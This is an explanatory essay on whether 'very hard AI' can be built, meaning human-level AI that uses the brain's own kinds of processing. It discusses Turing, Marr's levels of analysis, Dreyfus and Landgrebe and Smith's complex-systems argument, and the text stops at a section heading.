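# Can a human-level AI that works the way the brain does be built?

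## What "very hard AI" means and what the dispute is about

Very hard AI means a machine that would match human intelligence using the kinds of processing the brain uses. The phrase is not a standard term in artificial intelligence (AI). The closest term is probably "hard AI", as used in Middlesex University's *Soft AI vs. Hard AI*, a lecture slide by the computer scientist Chris Huyck. Soft AI solves a problem in any way it can, as Google search does. Hard AI solves it the way people do, and Huyck's example is ACT-R, a program that models human memory and reasoning. Other people use these words differently. Kode Vicious's column for programmers, *The Chess Player who Couldn't Pass the Salt*, answers a reader who takes "soft AI" to be another name for "weak AI", a term from philosophy.

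The question predates the term "very hard AI". Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, asked in 1950 whether machines can think, and philosophers, neuroscientists and engineers have disagreed about it ever since. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people having different goals.

### Performance, processing and mind

Human-level AI means a machine that does about as well as people across most mental tasks, by whatever method. People differ in how well they do, and Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, passes on a colleague's remark that a machine only has to get within the human range. The best-known test of this kind is the imitation game, which Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell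 which is which. Turing granted that a machine might think in some very unhuman way and fail the game for that reason, but thought nobody need worry about that objection if a machine could play the game well.

Matching the way the brain processes information is a separate goal from matching human performance. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) distinguish "human-level" from "human-like" AI. A system that solves mathematical problems correctly by methods foreign to human thought is human-level but may not be human-like. When they gave 117 people questions from nine common AI benchmarks, the people's answers agreed with the official ones only 69.7% of the time on average, so a machine with full marks would be answering quite unlike a person. However, Ying and colleagues judge likeness by behaviour, including patterns of error and uncertainty,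 and similar behaviour is only indirect evidence of similar processing.

Another goal is a machine with a conscious mind. The philosopher John Searle used the name "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. Textbooks often include the other goals under the same name. For example, Open University's *Strong artificial intelligence* describes a programme that imitates human mental processes, aims to build machines that are intelligent in the same way as humans, and may even produce sentient ones. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues similarly complain that "human intelligence" is ill-defined and often conflated with human psychology as a whole.

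Very hard AI aims to match both human performance and the way people process information. It leaves open whether such a machine would be conscious, so someone could accept that a machine reasons as well as a person, and in the same way, and still doubt that it feels anything.

### Digital, analog and computable

An abacus and a slide rule can both be used to multiply, but they represent numbers differently. On an abacus, each bead is either pushed across or not, and the pattern of beads represents a number digit by digit. A bead's exact position along the wire doesn't matter. On a slide rule, a number is a length. The user multiplies by laying one length after another and reading off the total, which works because the marks are spaced by their logarithms. Even a tiny movement of the slide changes the answer slightly.

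An abacus is digital because it represents quantities with a finite set of distinct symbols and changes them in separate steps. A slide rule is analog because it represents a quantity by a physical magnitude that varies with it. *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022) illustrates the same difference in electronic machines with the number 86. A digital circuit holds it as a row of binary digits, with five volts for each 1 and zero volts for each 0, while an analog circuit holds 86 volts at one point. Both kinds of circuit count as computers. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) describes computation in general as physical mechanisms manipulating physical representations, so a brain that turned out not to be digital might still compute.

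An analog device need not be continuous, although "analog" is often used to mean "continuous". The second hand of many clocks moves in jumps, yet its angle still represents the time. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) traces the word to computation by analogy, and the philosopher Corey Maley, quoted in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), also defines analog devices by how they represent things. In an analog device, he holds, a magnitude grows and shrinks with the thing it represents. On his account, smoothly varying signals would therefore not be enough to make the brain an analog computer.

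Turing's term was "discrete-state machine", meaning a machine that jumps between clearly separate states. One of Turing's examples was a light switch. Another was a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn each second unless a lever stops it, and that lights a lamp in one of its three positions. Three wheel positions and two lever positions give six cases, and a table of those six describes everything the machine will ever do. Turing added that, strictly speaking, no such machines exist, since everything moves continuously. A computer chip is also continuous, but engineers have designed it so that the in-between voltages do not matter.

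Turing explained what a digital computer can do by describing a clerk who follows fixed rules from a book and has an unlimited supply of paper. A Turing machine is the mathematical version of this clerk. It has a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols, one at a time, on an endless tape, and it is the standard model of a digital computer. A task, such as adding up a shopping bill, is computable if some Turing machine can do it. Some precisely stated tasks are not computable. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to find one method that decides, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops.

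Whether a task is computable doesn't depend on the device that performs it. Multiplication, for example, is computable even when an analog device such as a slide rule does it. So even if the brain is analog, it takes a further argument to show that no digital computer can do what the brain does. Turing showed that a single digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any discrete-state machine, but he also said that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine.

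### Doing the same thing, and doing it the same way

Suppose a machine sorts the list 5, 2, 8, 1 by finding the smallest number, putting it first, and repeating this with the remaining numbers. A second machine splits the list in half, sorts each half, and merges 2, 5 with 1, 8. Both end with 1, 2, 5, 8.

In Rapaport's terms, the merging machine simulates the searching machine because it computes the same function, which simulation allows it to do by any method. Emulation means doing the task "exactly" as the original does, with the same algorithm (step-by-step procedure) and perhaps the same internal arrangement of data. The merging machine would have emulated the original if it had searched for the smallest number each time. Rapaport admits that "exactly" is vague and treats simulation and emulation as the ends of a spectrum.

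A third machine, built from the same parts as the searching machine and wired the same way, would be a replica. It undergoes the same kind of physical process as the original and does not merely calculate it. A replica has no advantage over an emulation for sorting, because both produce a sorted list. It does for weather, because a computer that emulates a storm produces no rain. Rapaport holds that thinking is like sorting, so an emulation of thinking can be real thinking. A critic who believes that the brain's physical activity is itself part of thinking will say that thinking is like the storm. Usage of these terms varies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "emulation" for a device that has the brain's causal relations and is made of the same stuff, which is closer to a replica.

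An observer can't tell from the output which method a machine used, but might be able to tell from how long it took. On a list of a thousand numbers, the searching machine makes 499,500 comparisons and the merging machine fewer than 9,000. Both methods are tractable, meaning that the time they take grows at a reasonable (polynomial) rate with the size of the problem. A machine that tried every possible order until it found the right one would compute the same function, but its method would be intractable, since even a hundred numbers have about 10<sup>158</sup> orders. A task can therefore be computable even if a particular method of doing it would take too long to be practical.

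Psychologists have their own terms for much the same distinction. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) takes them from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also share an algorithm and the basic operations it runs on. The paper's example of weak equivalence is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained further on more than ten million choices people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices in tasks outside its training better than models that psychologists designed for those tasks. Yet it often still fits people's choices after experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading. A person without the instructions would behave differently, so Centaur presumably reaches the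 same answers by a different process.

Richardson and colleagues think AI should give up on Pylyshyn's stronger standard, which they find neither attainable nor desirable. They would compare people and machines by looser features of process, such as repeated trial and revision. They consider the stronger standard unattainable because a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is unlikely to arrive at the brain's algorithm by training on text. That is plausible, but it is weak evidence against very hard AI, because designers could set out to copy the brain's algorithm instead.

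### What "brain-like" can mean

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, argued in the book *Vision* (1982) that understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds, and Marr derives this from what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, neither reordering the goods nor splitting them into two piles changes the total, and a refund cancels a purchase. Together, these conditions define addition. The middle level is the procedure, which for most registers means adding ordinary numerals from right to left and carrying. The bottom level is the physical hardware. A child who adds on paper may use the same procedure as the register without any of its hardware.

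| Marr's level | Cash register | What "brain-like" means at this level |
|---|---|---|
| What is computed, and why | Addition, because of what shoppers expect of a bill | The machine gives the answers a person would give |
| By what procedure | Numerals, working from the right and carrying | The machine uses the brain's internal codes and steps |
| In what physical form | Gears or transistors | The machine has neurons, or parts that behave physically as neurons do |

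Ying and colleagues point out that a machine can be human-like at any one of these levels without being human-like at the others. Human-level AI requires roughly the top level. Very hard AI also requires the middle level and, on a strict reading, the bottom one too, in which case only a replica would qualify. People who write about "the brain's kind of processing" seldom say which level they mean. For example, the claim that a brain-like machine must be analog could be about how the brain represents things or what it is made of.

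Marr held that the levels are only loosely tied. Hardware favours some procedures over others. A brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas a conventional computer of Marr's day had about as many connections as switching elements, so brains are better suited to doing many things at once. But Marr did not consider this a deep difference, since a programmer can rewrite any parallel procedure as a serial one. The rewritten program does the same task, but it is less clear whether it still counts as the brain's procedure, which matters for very hard AI.

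Experiments can sometimes settle questions about the middle level. Marr and Tomaso Poggio devised two procedures, based on the same theory of the task, for judging depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Different procedures tend to fail in different ways when the task gets harder, and tests of human vision ruled out the earlier procedure and favoured the later one. Judging depth is a narrow skill, though, and nobody has done the same for thought in general.

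### The positions and where they part

Critics give three arguments that nobody can build very hard AI. The first is that we know too little about the mind to define the problem of modelling it. A well-defined modelling problem specifies the system, the variables that matter, the level of detail and the criterion for success. "Predict high water at Dover to within ten minutes" comes close to meeting that standard, but "model the sea" does not, and on this view "model the mind" is even less well defined. The second argument is that the mind is a complex system, meaning that it has many interacting parts, depends on its own history and is hard to predict. The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no mathematics can model such a system as well as AI would require. The third argument is that the brain's processing is not digital, which scientists have long disagreed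 about. *Is Information in the Brain Represented in Continuous or Discrete Form?* (2018) contrasts the digital theory of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts with Karl Lashley's remark that the brain is "an analogical machine, not digital", and treats the question as unresolved.

The opposing view is that the brain is a physical system that engineers could in principle copy, part by part if necessary. A fifth position is that human-level AI does not need to copy the brain, and its defenders can point to what AI systems already do by other means. This position is more a reason not to mind whether very hard AI is possible than an answer to that question, and someone can hold it while also believing that the brain cannot be copied.

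The disagreement depends on three questions that theorems and experiments can help answer. The first is whether an observer can learn how an unknown system will behave by watching it, without first understanding its insides. The second is whether digital steps can approximate analog processes closely enough that the difference stops mattering. The third is how much of a brain researchers have reproduced so far. That answer depends on the level of detail, meaning the smallest parts a model represents, which could be regions, neurons, synapses (the junctions between neurons) or molecules. A model that reproduced the firing of every neuron but left out the chemistry would succeed at the level of neurons and fail at the level of molecules.

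## The view that the mind is too little known for modelling it to be a well-defined problem

Some critics of very hard AI think nobody has stated what a model of the mind would have to reproduce. Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017), in *Toward the Starting Line*, write that many experts consider strong, or hard, AI a problem that is still not well defined. They are engineers who would like to see such machines, so the objection is not limited to people who think the project is hopeless. They think scientists know too little about how brains work and store information, and that nobody has a mathematical description of the creativity, flexibility and autonomy that a human-like machine should have.

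The critics hold that we know too little about the mind even to state the task of modelling it. Ignorance alone does not make a problem ill-defined, since someone who knows nothing about tides can still understand the task of predicting high water at Dover.

### What a modelling problem has to specify

In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called a problem well defined if there is a test for proposed solutions that will confirm a correct one in a finite number of steps. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 is well defined, since anyone offered 83 and 97 can check them by multiplying. McCarthy added that some worthwhile problems are not well defined. They have more or less satisfactory answers, and nobody can decide in a reasonable time whether a given answer could be better. Modelling the mind seems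 to be one of these problems.

A model of a physical thing needs a specific question as well as a test. Blohm, Kording and Schrater (2020), in *A How-to-Model Guide for Neuroscience*, imagine an archaeologist who digs up a clock without knowing what it is for. They say "Model a clock" would be a bad goal because it leaves open which observations matter and what would count as success or failure. A good goal would be to answer "How do the angles of the hands predict the time of the day?" This question specifies the variables (the angles and the time), lets the modeller ignore what the clock is made of, and allows the model to be judged by the error in its predicted time. Blohm and colleagues also want modellers to decide in advance when to stop, since a vague question tends to grow into a bigger one.

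To be well-defined, the problem of modelling a mind must specify a bounded system, variables, a level of detail and a test of success. It must also specify whose mind to model, because people differ from one another much more than two clocks from the same factory do.

### What is missing for the mind

It is unclear where the system to be modelled ends. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a review of attempts to reproduce brains in software, reports that experts disagree about whether a faithful copy would need the whole body, the brain alone or only some brain regions. The system may even extend beyond the body. A clerk who multiplies two long numbers with a pencil keeps the intermediate results on paper, and when Turing compared a clerk with a computer, the computer's store corresponded mainly to that paper.

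It is no clearer which variables a model should include. At a discussion in Manchester in October 1949, recorded in *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the zoologist J. Z. Young complained to Turing and others that "no one knows just what to measure". Researchers can now measure far more, but they still disagree about what matters. For example, *Credibility, Replicability, and Reproducibility in Simulation for Biomedicine and Clinical Applications* (2018) notes that there is no broad agreement on the relevance of particular bands of brain oscillation. Zanichelli and colleagues list other candidates, including hormones, ion concentrations and glial cells (brain cells other than neurons). Some of the vagueness comes from poor reporting. *Towards Reproducible Descriptions of Neuronal Network Models* (2009) found that none of the published model descriptions it reviewed explicitly stated the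 model's input and output variables, which would have been easy to do.

No one knows how detailed the model must be, either. A faithful copy might need every neuron, or it might need individual molecules and the shapes they fold into. *The art of modeling gene regulatory circuits* (2024) cites a joke by the scientists Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener that the best model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one. A modeller who avoided the choice by including everything would likewise end up with a model as complicated as the brain itself.

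There is no agreed test of success either. The imitation game tests performance, but very hard AI also needs a test of processing. Zanichelli and colleagues say that brain emulation has no standard evaluation criteria, and they illustrate why output is a poor guide. A language model trained on someone's diary could convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. A true emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that there was none.

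As for whose mind to model, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson told the Manchester meeting that recordings of brain waves vary with blood sugar and much else, so researchers could never be sure they had a "normal" subject. Turing thought of an adult mind as the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, and no two people share all three. The choice of person hardly matters for human-level AI, since any mind within the human range would do. It matters more for a machine meant to work as a brain does, because researchers rarely have data on both the wiring and the activity of the same individual's brain and may have to combine data from several brains.

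Combining working systems does not always produce a working system. Suppose that two clocks each drive the hour hand by gearing down the minute hand's motion by a factor of twelve. One gears it down by three and then four, the other by four and then three. A clock with the average of their gears would gear it down by 3.5 twice, a factor of 12.25, so its hour hand would take twelve and a quarter hours to go round instead of twelve.

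These gaps are hard to fill one at a time. A modeller can safely ignore the metal in a clock because we know it doesn't affect the time the clock tells. Nobody knows which details of a brain make no difference to intelligence, so nobody can justify leaving any out. Finding out seems to require a working model, which is what the modeller was trying to build.

### Turing's challenge

An engineer who skipped these questions and searched for a program that matched a person's recorded inputs and outputs might fail to find one. Turing described a case in 1950 in which such a search would fail. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, the program returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these replies "to be able to predict any replies to untried values".

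Trying every number would take too long. If the digits are decimal, there are 10<sup>16</sup> possible numbers. At two seconds each, an investigator could try about 16 billion of them in a thousand years, which is fewer than two in every million.

Guessing the program is no better. If each unit of storage is one bit (a single 0 or 1), the store has 2<sup>1000</sup> possible contents, or about 10<sup>301</sup>. A computer that tested a trillion of them every second for 1,000 years would test about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, a negligible fraction. The true number may be even larger, because Copeland and Proudfoot (2023), in *Turing’s Wager?*, take a unit to be a line of 40 bits, which would give about 10<sup>12,041</sup> possible contents.

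### From the program to the brain

In *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*, Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017) extend the example to the brain. A brain receives tens of thousands of inputs from receptors around the body, and its calculations are far more complicated than anything one programmer could write. They reason that if working out Turing's program would take a thousand years, working out the brain would take much longer. They call this argument "Turing's wager", although Turing did not mention a bet.

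People who hold this view concede that two things have improved since 1950. Researchers can now measure activity inside the brain, such as the rate at which neurons fire, and use the measurements to rule out some of the candidate equations. Computers can also test thousands of candidates a second, whereas people once had to do the testing themselves.

Thwaites and colleagues do not think this is enough. Someone has to propose the candidates before a computer can test them, and few people have proposed equations for complicated abilities such as recognising faces or understanding language. Three of the most popular searches in the Kymata Atlas, a University of Cambridge database of equations for brain processes, are "morality", "consciousness" and "ego", and nobody has captured any of these in an equation. They also argue that there are too many candidates. Even for the Manchester program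 there may be more candidates than atoms in the observable universe, so faster computers and sharper brain scans will make little difference in the foreseeable future.

The shortage of candidates is a real difficulty, and it is partly the problem of definition again, since nobody can write an equation for morality without first deciding what it should predict. The number of candidates is weaker evidence, because the difficulty of finding a rule depends on what kind of rule it is. If Turing's program had just added seven to every number, it could have used the same 1,000 units of storage and been one of the same 10<sup>301</sup> possibilities, but anyone would have spotted the rule after a few replies. Theorems about learning a system from its behaviour make this dependence precise.

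Copeland and Proudfoot suspect that Turing's rule was especially difficult to work out because his program imitated a cipher machine. Turing had broken German ciphers during the war and afterwards advised GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency. The machine was perhaps a version of the German army's "Tunny" with ten rotating wheels, whose settings would have taken up only 403 bits. Probably nobody will ever know whether they are right, but the possibility alone is enough to undermine the inference from the program to the brain. Ciphers are designed so that their output reveals as little as possible about the method, so a simple cipher machine can be harder to work out than a complicated machine of another sort. A church organ has many more parts than a combination lock, yet a stranger could learn what its keys do in an afternoon. Brains may still be hard to understand, but they did not evolve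 to hide how they work, so Turing's program is no guide to how long understanding them will take.

Being able to look inside a system also matters more than Thwaites and colleagues allow. The Manchester computer's high-speed store held each bit as a dot of light on the face of a cathode-ray tube, small for 1 and large for 0. Someone who could see the dots could have copied out a program stored there without guessing. Nobody knows how to read a brain's memory like this, though, and even complete access might not bring understanding. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understood. The methods found patterns in the data but did not usefully explain how the chip processes information.

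### What Turing used the program to show

Thwaites and colleagues present Turing as a sceptic about describing the brain mathematically, but Turing used the program to answer sceptics who relied on what he called the argument from informality of behaviour. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both lights shine at once. Turing agreed that no set of rules could cover every eventuality. The sceptics concluded that people cannot be machines, because anyone who lived by a complete set of rules would be no better than a machine.

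This conclusion does not follow. If it has rained, the street is wet, but a street can be wet without rain. Similarly, a person might be a machine without living by a complete set of rules.

Turing thought the argument appealed to people because they confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is a precept that people can know about and act on, such as stopping at red lights. A law of behaviour is a law of nature applied to a human body, and Turing's example is that a man will squeak if you pinch him. If people had no complete set of laws of behaviour, they would not be machines. However, it is much harder to be sure that no such set of laws exists than to be sure that no complete set of rules of conduct does. Scientists can look for laws only by observation, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which they could say they had searched enough.

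The Manchester program followed exact laws, because Turing had written them, yet he thought that a thousand years of observation would not reveal them. So failing to find laws of behaviour does not show that there are none. The example shows that such laws can be very hard to find, but it gives no reason to think that machines cannot think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* adds that laws would not distinguish people from machines. In a deterministic world both follow laws, and in a world with real chance neither has to, because a programmer can let random events affect what a machine does.

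Turing had made the same point at the 1949 meeting. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy, said that a machine is fully specifiable while a mind is not. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that it would be impossible to find the program in quite a simple machine, and that "we are in the same position as regards the brain". Copeland and Proudfoot say that Turing never connected the program with the prospects for modelling the brain. This remark comes closer to making that connection than they allow, although Turing made it to deny that the mind is unspecifiable.

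Thwaites and colleagues also claim only that modelling the brain is time-consuming, not that it is impossible. They recommend working on particular medical conditions and technologies, and looking for basic principles of the cortex that would reduce the number of candidates. Both approaches replace an ill-defined problem with better-defined ones.

Turing's example does raise a difficulty for very hard AI beyond prediction. A program that predicted every reply correctly might still use a different method from Turing's, as with the two sorting machines. An investigator who wanted to find Turing's own method would then have more to discover.

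### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known critic of early AI, thought that Turing's distinction did not settle the matter. *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) gives the example of a cyclist who keeps upright by shifting weight. An observer could describe the ride with a rule that the cyclist steers along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. At half the speed, the curves must be four times as tight. The cyclist does not consciously follow this rule, and Dreyfus saw no reason to suppose they follow it unconsciously. The rule describes what a successful rider does but doesn't explain what happens in the rider's brain or mind.

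Dreyfus doubted that rules could reproduce skilled behaviour. The sentence "The idea is in the pen" is clear to people discussing promising authors, although it breaks ordinary rules about what can be inside a pen. A programmer could add a rule for when to break those rules, but the machine would then need another rule for when to apply that one, and so on. People escape this regress because at some point the situation makes the meaning obvious. Dreyfus argued that a computer is not in a situation, so it can end the regress only at facts that mean the same in every context, and he saw no reason to think that human life consists of such facts.

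Dreyfus also answered Turing directly. He accepted that the nervous system presumably obeys physics and chemistry, so a digital computer with enough memory and time could in principle calculate what the nervous system will do. But he argued that this computer would process information about chemicals, whereas the person processes information about, say, a conversation. Dreyfus thought AI researchers needed different laws, ones connecting what people perceive with what they do, and had no evidence that such laws exist. He said it was not even clear what a human being's inputs and outputs are.

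This is a good criticism of anyone who moves from "people obey physics" to "people follow something like a program". It is weaker against Turing's reply, which required only that nobody had ruled out laws of behaviour. It also leaves open copying the brain as a physical system. Dreyfus suspected that the calculations would be too large for any possible computer, but that objection is about the amount of computation, not a lack of know-how.

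Dreyfus criticised researchers who were trying to build intelligence from explicit rules and facts. When Dreyfus (1992) reissued his book as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he called it "a view of a bygone period of history". Engineers now train neural networks on examples instead, and *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) reports that AI practitioners often dismiss Dreyfus for this reason. The paper objects that these networks calculate what is relevant without caring about it. This lack of care may bear on whether they have minds, but a network can handle an odd sentence correctly without caring about the conversation.

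Some writers still hold that nobody could write down know-how, even in principle. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues this because a skilled person and the world continuously affect each other. It rejects the view, which it attributes to Collins, that the physics of cycling is fully explicable and people just can't calculate fast enough to use it. Collins has the stronger position on modelling, since a skill that is impossible to teach from a book may still be possible to model. Planets also affect one another continuously and follow no instructions, yet differential equations describe their motion.

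Neural networks weaken the case against human-level AI, but they do not make very hard AI better defined. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) treats tacit knowledge as implicitly represented rules that affect a system's behaviour, so a network could have know-how that nobody wrote down. Budding also says that we do not know how language models work or what they learn from their data. Engineers who trained a network to match a person's skill would have two systems they did not understand, and they would need to understand something about both to tell whether the two worked the same way.

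### Starting before the problem is defined

Many sciences made progress before anyone could define their problems well. At the Manchester meeting, the mathematician Max Newman suggested starting as the early atomists did, with a "billiard ball" hypothesis that was obviously wrong but gave them somewhere to begin. Young and Jefferson agreed. Polanyi asked how anyone could model something like seeing in depth, and about three decades later Marr and Poggio had two rival procedures for it that experiments could distinguish. Turing also thought conjectures were valuable because they suggest lines of research, as long as nobody confuses them with proved facts.

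Modellers also improve their questions as they go. Blohm and colleagues consider choosing the question the hardest step, and say that people often return to it when later steps fail. A modeller needs a working model to learn what a working model must include, but can get around this circularity by revising the model. The modeller can leave something out, see whether the predictions get worse, and put it back if they do. Zanichelli and colleagues propose doing this with small animals such as worms, fruit flies and young zebrafish, by collecting data on structure, activity and molecules from the same individuals. They regard the choice of variables as a strictly empirical question.

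That answer is convincing for the variables and the level of detail, but it relies on having a test. The atomists could improve on the billiard-ball model because they could compare its predictions with measurements of real gases. Researchers can likewise test whether glial cells matter for predicting when a fish's neurons fire. But they can't determine by experiment which differences between a model and a person are small enough to ignore, because that depends on what they want the model to be. Suppose a model of someone's brain reasons just as the person does but takes twice as long, or forgets different things. Whether it has the same kind of processing is partly a matter of definition.

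Turing avoided this problem for performance by using the imitation game as the test, but there is no agreed test for whether a machine processes information the way the brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues propose minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation, though they add that a model could meet them all and still be inaccurate.

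## The view that no mathematics can model a system as complex as the brain

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human-level AI is impossible because it would take mathematics that nobody will ever have. They believe that modelling the human mind would be impossible even if scientists agreed on what to model. They think Dreyfus was right about early AI, but they base their own case on the theory of complex systems. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so their argument does not depend on the existence of a soul.

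### The argument

Slightly simplified, the argument has four premises:

1. Only a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system could give a machine human-level intelligence.
2. Emulating a system in software requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
4. Nobody can build a model of this sort for a complex system.

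Landgrebe and Smith conclude that human-level AI is impossible. They think the same reasoning rules out a machine with the general intelligence of a crow.

They mainly use "impossible" to mean mathematically impossible, like a general method for solving the halting problem, so better data and faster computers would not help. They also compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine.

Their use of "emulation" is less clear. The definition Rapaport quotes from them seems to require only that one thing imitate another's behaviour. But they also say that explaining the mind in enough detail would mean understanding every cell that contributes to consciousness, so Rapaport takes them to want a detailed copy of the process.

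In 2024 the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* published a symposium on the book, with papers by Rapaport and other critics and a reply from Landgrebe and Smith.

### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can predict from equations and rules. They regard a nuclear reactor as a logic system that becomes a complex system if it gets out of control.

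Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, describes the seven properties they attribute to complex systems. Such a system gains and loses parts, and its parts play different roles, which can change. All four fundamental forces act in it together. It takes in energy from outside, its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting, and tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. It is also non-ergodic. Living things have all seven properties.

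A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling one die six thousand times and rolling six thousand dice once both give an average of about 3.5. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) uses a gamble from Ole Peters as an example of a process that is not ergodic. Each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the total money held by a very large group of players grows by about 5% per round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by only 0.9. Someone who starts with £100 and wins 50 of 100 rounds ends up with about 52 pence. The average over all possible players is about £13,150, because a few extremely lucky ones hold nearly all the money.

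A process is Markovian if its next step depends only on its present state. In snakes and ladders, a player's chances depend on the counter's current square, not on how it got there. Dealing from a pack of cards is non-Markovian for someone who sees only the latest card, because the chance of an ace depends on how many aces have already gone. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith say that conversations are non-Markovian, as are brain processes in general. In a conversation, for example, what "yes" means may depend on a remark from twenty minutes earlier.

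The past can also change the system itself, as when a brain learns. Each person who cuts across a lawn flattens some grass, which makes the next person more likely to take the same route, so two identical lawns can end up with different paths.

A short program could model the gamble, the cards or the lawn. For the cards, it would just keep a list of those already drawn, and the next step would again depend only on the present state. Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble is a simple example and that real complex systems are different. They may be right, but then being non-ergodic or non-Markovian is not enough to make a system impossible to model mathematically, and they need a further reason to think that the brain cannot be modelled.

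### Whether a machine needs to emulate the brain

Rapaport rejects the premise that only an emulation would count. He sees AI research as finding out how much of thinking a computer can do, and he would also count a machine that gets similar results by another method. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

Landgrebe and Smith replied that programs of this kind are narrow. A Go program can beat any human player, but they don't call it intelligent, because it cannot find new solutions to problems it has never encountered. The theory of complex systems doesn't establish whether AI in general has this limitation.

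Rapaport's objection does not help very hard AI, which has to use the brain's kinds of processing. Someone who wanted to build it would have to emulate the brain or make a replica. A replica would not run on a mathematical model of the brain, so to rule it out, Landgrebe and Smith also have to claim that engineers can build only what they can predict. They do claim this, but it is doubtful. Rapaport points out that their own examples of systems that cannot be analysed mathematically include steam engines and computers, which people build all the time. In their reply, Landgrebe and Smith say that there is no mathematical model of how tyres slow down a car or an aeroplane, and manufacturers test tyres instead.

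### Forecasting the weather and producing weather

People use weather models both to forecast what the actual atmosphere will do and to simulate realistic weather. No model is good at forecasting whether it will be raining on a particular street at three o'clock a month from now. But a good model that runs for a month will generate fronts, storms and dry spells much like real ones, and about as often, even if the particular storms it generates never happen.

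A simple rule shows how a model can fail to forecast a process and still behave like it. The rule takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself, multiplies the result by 4, and repeats. Starting from 0.2 gives 0.64, then 0.92, then 0.29. Starting from 0.201 gives nearly the same numbers at first, but by the ninth step one series has reached 0.96 and the other 0.45, so a tiny error at the start ruins the forecast. Yet from almost any starting number, a third of the values fall below 0.25 in the long run, so a model with the wrong starting number would still behave like the original over time. The proportions agree because the rule is ergodic. Runs of a non-ergodic process may not share the same proportions, but a program can still produce typical runs, as it can with the gamble.

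Simon applies the distinction to brains. Forecasters can't say far in advance which houses a hurricane will hit, but a computer can simulate a hurricane that behaves the way hurricanes do. Similarly, a computer model of someone's brain might choose differently from that person when two options are finely balanced, and still be just as intelligent. Simon compares this with the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine and sampler that people made music with even though it could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing.

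Human-level AI only has to produce the kind of behaviour humans produce, and so does very hard AI, unless the aim is to copy a particular person. Landgrebe and Smith therefore have to show that no model can produce behaviour of that kind. Chaos only prevents a model from forecasting a particular person's behaviour for long. That person's identical twin couldn't forecast it for long either, but still has human-level intelligence.

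Rapaport makes the related objection that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection. They write that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides, but human drivers have accidents too. Landgrebe and Smith replied that perfection plays no part in their argument, and that we have no idea how to emulate a mind at any level of exactness. Simon reports that they call a model "adequate" if its errors don't matter for its purpose, which supports their first point. But they also argue that even an approximation must fail, because its results will diverge from reality exponentially fast. This is a good objection to a long-range forecast, but it doesn't show that the approximation will behave less intelligently than the original.

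In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith call a weather forecast a "partial emulation" of the weather and say that machines can at best produce partial emulations of the mind. That may be true, but what such an emulation leaves out may not be needed for intelligence.

They also reply that a program whose output resembles a complex system's is not itself a complex system. This would matter if only a complex system could think, which they would have to show separately. Some programs are unpredictable too. Simon mentions the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, where one has to run the program to see what it will do. Landgrebe and Smith further replied in 2026 that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and could not predict an open environment. But any brain goes through only one course of events,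 and people can't predict their environment very well either. Simon's example is someone who doesn't know what the weather will be and packs both suntan lotion and an umbrella.

### No known mathematics and no possible mathematics

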